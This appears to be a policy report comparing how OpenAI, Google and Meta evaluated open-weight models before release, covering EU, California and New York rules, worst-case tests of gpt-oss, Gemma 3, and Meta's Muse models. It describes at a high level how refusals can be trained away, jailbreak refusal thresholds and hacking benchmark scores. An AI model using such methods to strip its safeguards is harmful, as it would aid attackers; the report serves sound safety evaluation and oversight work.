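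Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. The EU's Code of Practice, published a month earlier, is a voluntary way to show compliance. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of open models with systemic risk have to run evaluations and adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity under the Code. The Centre for Future Generations explains that, because open models are hard to monitor, the Code emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model. A company that substantially changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes legally responsible for the new version, which is a sensible rule for businesses but will not deter criminals.

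The Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Meta's framework at the time left out the last two. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to show compliance. Constantin reported that in September 2026 Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3. If those models carry systemic risk, releasing the weights will not reduce the testing Meta must do.

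California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have no separate rule for open weights. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a large company that publishes the weights of such a model must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. Training Llama 3.1 took less than half the 10^26 operations needed to qualify.

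SB 53 also adopts one of the competing baselines for marginal risk. It excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the public source is not a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the public source, but not a competitor's chatbot.

None of these laws sets the level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call for shared standards with conditions that tighten as models become more capable. In high-stakes fields, some weights might then be available only to verified users. Until governments or the industry agree on such standards, each developer decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to release openly.

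## How companies assessed the models whose weights they released

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had postponed the release a month earlier to allow more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, refuses many dangerous requests in its published form. Before releasing it, OpenAI's researchers trained away the refusals and taught the model more about dangerous subjects, as an attacker could do after the release. Their 2025 paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes versions of gpt-oss that they trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Few attackers have OpenAI's computing power or its experience in training models,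 so the results are a reasonable estimate of the worst that anyone could do with the weights soon after release.

OpenAI compared these versions with o3, a closed model that it had rated below its High threshold in both domains. They did worse than o3, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was also below High. It also compared them with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what open models could do, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

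The comparison with o3 depends on o3's own rating, which Stein-Perlman had questioned. If o3 was actually above the threshold, gpt-oss could score somewhat lower than o3 and still be above it. OpenAI also kept the threshold it used for its closed models rather than lowering it for a release it could not reverse. The comparison with other open models avoids both problems because it does not depend on where OpenAI set the threshold.

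OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. They read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the method and did not test the model themselves, so they could have missed a mistake in the experiments. But they saw the work while OpenAI could still change it or withhold the weights.

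The gpt-oss release shows that a large company can carry out the stricter assessment, at least for two dangers. For AI research, OpenAI tested the ordinary version of the model, without retraining it to be better at such work, and found it below High.

### Google's Gemma 3

Gemma is Google's family of small open-weight models. Google released Gemma 3, whose largest version has 27 billion parameters, in March 2025, about three weeks before Llama 4. The new models were better at science than earlier ones, so Google checked whether they could help someone make harmful substances. According to the Gemma 3 technical report, Google tested them with multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a separate set of questions on chemical hazards. Google judged the models' knowledge of these subjects to be low but published no scores.

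Google published scores for hacking, persuasion and autonomy when it released Gemma 2 in June 2024. The Gemma 3 report has no results on any of the three, so Google's reporting on its open models shrank, much as Meta's did.

Google could reasonably do less testing than OpenAI, because Gemma 3 was smaller and further behind the best closed models. But Google did not report retraining Gemma 3 to find out how much dangerous capability an attacker could add. Without scores, outsiders can't tell how far Google's "low" rating was from a dangerous level, or whether the next Gemma is getting closer to it.

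### Muse Spark stays on Meta's servers

In April 2026, Meta released its first Muse model, Muse Spark, only as part of its assistant, Meta AI. Meta had assessed that, without safeguards, the model was probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. To reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", Meta used three kinds of safeguard: refusals on dangerous topics, systems that detect and deter people who keep trying, and monitoring of suspicious users' behaviour over time.

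Meta could not rely on any of the three outside its own servers, so the "moderate or lower" rating applied to Muse Spark inside Meta AI and would not have applied to a downloadable copy.

Meta had some evidence that releasing the weights would add little risk. Some of its tests covered bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers usually fail, and it ran the same tests on three open-weight models it did not name.

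| Bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark was clearly ahead only on chemical threats. In April 2026, someone seeking this kind of help could already download a model nearly as good.

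Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk", which fits the baseline in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The baseline in the 2025 framework could include rival AI models. The 2026 version excludes them by counting an outcome as new if people could not achieve it "without access to general-purpose AI". Under this baseline, a dangerous open model from another company does not lower the risk Meta assigns to its own.

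Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He said this in October, just after Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more capable model that it also kept closed. This practice is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warning that it is dangerous for a laboratory to keep its most powerful model for itself. It resembles OpenAI's approach in 2025, when OpenAI kept o3 closed and released the weights of a weaker model.

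### Muse Spark 1.1 and its "high risk" ratings

Meta released its next version, Muse Spark 1.1, on July 9, 2026, again as a closed model. This time outside developers could build products on it through an API, which lets other programs use the model. Assessing the model without safeguards, Meta kept the "high risk" rating for chemical and biological weapons and could no longer rule out that level for hacking. With safeguards, Meta put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower".

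The change in hacking took three months. Each score below counts a single attempt at each task.

| Hacking test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Meta's selection of hacking exercises | 72.0% | 89.9% | – |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| CyScenarioBench | 0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |

Meta's framework tests hacking ability in two steps. If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple exercises within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it "high risk" and moves on to harder tests, such as breaking into a corporate network without setting off an alarm. Muse Spark 1.1 passed the first step, solving more than 90% of Cybench with one attempt each. It did poorly on the more complex tests, including CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. On ExploitGym, it scored 0.8%, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. Meta could have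 used those low scores to argue for a lower rating, but it kept the higher one, which was cautious and sensible because the scores might rise with better tools.

The July report also makes clear what Meta means by an unmitigated model. Meta tested up to three versions of Muse Spark 1.1:

- **System:** the model with all the safeguards that surround it in Meta's products and API.
- **Unmitigated:** the same model without those surrounding safeguards. It has still had its refusal training.
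- **Helpful:** a helpful-only version.

An "unmitigated" model in this sense can therefore still refuse requests, so a rating based on it alone could understate the risk of an open release.

### Muse Glimmer

On August 10, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a good home computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning that it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. According to the model card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces in *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, Glimmer did not count as frontier AI under Meta's framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three domains.

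Meta tested Glimmer only for chemical and biological risks. It inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark's, reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker. It could not do the same for chemical and biological risks because Muse Spark had probably been "high risk" in that area.

The table compares Glimmer's results with those of other open-weight models and of Muse Spark 1.1, which was still closed. The results for the first four models come from Glimmer's card, and those in the last column come from Meta's July report.

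| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 53.2% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Hazardous biology questions (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Hazardous chemistry questions (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
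| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% | 88.0% |

Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a much larger open model, on all six tests. Gemma 4, Google's open model of about Glimmer's size, beat it on four of them. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". It also ran its bottleneck tests and again reached "moderate or lower", but the card gives no scores for those tests.

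This is a good use of marginal risk, because an attacker who wanted help with virology would do better to start from Kimi K3, which was already available and scored eleven points higher. Meta's framework sets a different standard, which leaves other AI models out of the baseline, but Meta did not have to apply it because Glimmer fell outside the framework. The two standards would lead to different conclusions for a model as capable as Muse Spark.

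The inference about hacking is a little weaker than the card suggests. In April, Meta based Muse Spark's "moderate or lower" rating mainly on the model's limited ability, but also cited its refusals and Meta's systems for monitoring misuse. Meta cannot rely on either once people have Glimmer's weights. The card mentions no attempt to train Glimmer for misuse and no outside review. This was probably enough for a small model with no great lead over others of its size. Still, Meta already had hacking tests and could have run them on Glimmer with little effort, measuring its ability instead of inferring it.

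### Muse Spark Open

Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported that on the day Meta released Glimmer, it also promised to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on October 15, just over nine weeks later. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the released model is version 1.2.

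Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the open release. In its announcement, Meta said it had evaluated the model for "the most severe risks" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

Three months earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" before safeguards. Whether the October statement is reassuring depends on what state the model was in when Meta tested it:

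| Version tested | What a low score would show |
|---|---|
| As released, with refusals | People who use the model unaltered get little dangerous help |
| Helpful-only | Removing the refusals does not make the model dangerous |
| Trained further for misuse | Even a skilled team would get little more out of it |

OpenAI tested gpt-oss in the third way. In its April framework, Meta promised to do the same with any model whose weights it was considering releasing, training the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Meta also said it would judge an open model's safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model, but a closed model's safeguards only against people trying to get round them from outside.

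Meta's October announcement does not specify which version of the model it rated. It cites results showing "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", which must come from a model with its refusals in place. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the model card as saying that the extra training makes the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". A model without those guardrails, meaning outer filters and monitoring, can still refuse requests, so this passage doesn't show which version Meta rated either.

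If the April thresholds still applied, it is hard to see how Spark Open could have passed with its safeguards removed. Lambert thinks it is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with added safety training, and notes that this training would have lowered its score by only one point on a broad index of ability kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Training a model to refuse does not normally remove what it knows. Unless version 1.2 was much worse at biology than version 1.1, Spark Open probably still had the abilities that earned the "high risk" rating in July.

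Meta could still have cleared the model for a few reasons. It may have found that the new refusals persist when people retrain the model, which would be an important result worth publishing in detail. It may have decided after closer testing that the July ratings were too cautious. Or it may have changed the standard. The October announcement cites a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", while the April and July reports cite the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and a new document could contain new thresholds.

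Meta may also have relied on the refusals alone. The April framework gives examples of refusal rates Meta would accept for a model rated above "moderate or lower". On BioTIER, a set of requests related to biological weapons, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under typical jailbreaks. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7% without jailbreaks. This rule makes some sense for a closed model but is a poor test for an open one.

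PyTorch, whose software many developers use to train models, published tools for further training of Spark Open on the day the model was released. Meta recommends these tools, which help honest developers but also make it faster for others to remove the model's refusals. The licence includes an acceptable use policy, but Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

Meta's strongest defence would be the argument it used for Glimmer, that other open models are already as good. Lambert ranks Spark Open behind the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out in July and August. On the six chemical and biological tests above, Muse Spark 1.1 was two to six points ahead of Kimi K3 on four, level on one and almost six points behind on the other. If Spark Open's results are similar, its release gave attackers little they could not already download, and the added risk may well have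 been small even if the model is "high risk" without its safeguards. But Meta did not make this argument in its announcement, and its April framework would not have allowed it as a reason for a lower rating.

Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so the weights were available before the full report. In its April framework, Meta had committed to publishing a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" and to updating it promptly when a closed model becomes open. OpenAI published its worst-case results on the day it released gpt-oss.

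Meta did not answer the main question in its announcement, though one sentence would have been enough. It already knew how to make a helpful-only version, since it had made one of Muse Spark 1.1 for the July report. The announcement also does not mention any review by Meta's independent directors, although Zuckerberg had said in August that they would check whether each release met the company's safety criteria. Under the April framework, a release is approved by either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, who works under the chief AI officer.

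The table compares what the companies reported about five open-weight releases. The entries for Muse Spark Open describe Meta's announcement.

| Model | Domains tested | Further training for misuse | Outside review | Comparison with existing open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Yes, in biology and hacking | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method | Yes, with results |
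| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | None reported | None reported | None reported for dangerous abilities |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking | None reported | None disclosed | "Peer models" tested for hacking, no results |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Chemistry and biology; hacking and loss of control inferred | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes, with results in chemistry and biology |
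| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | "The most severe risks", not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for dangerous abilities |
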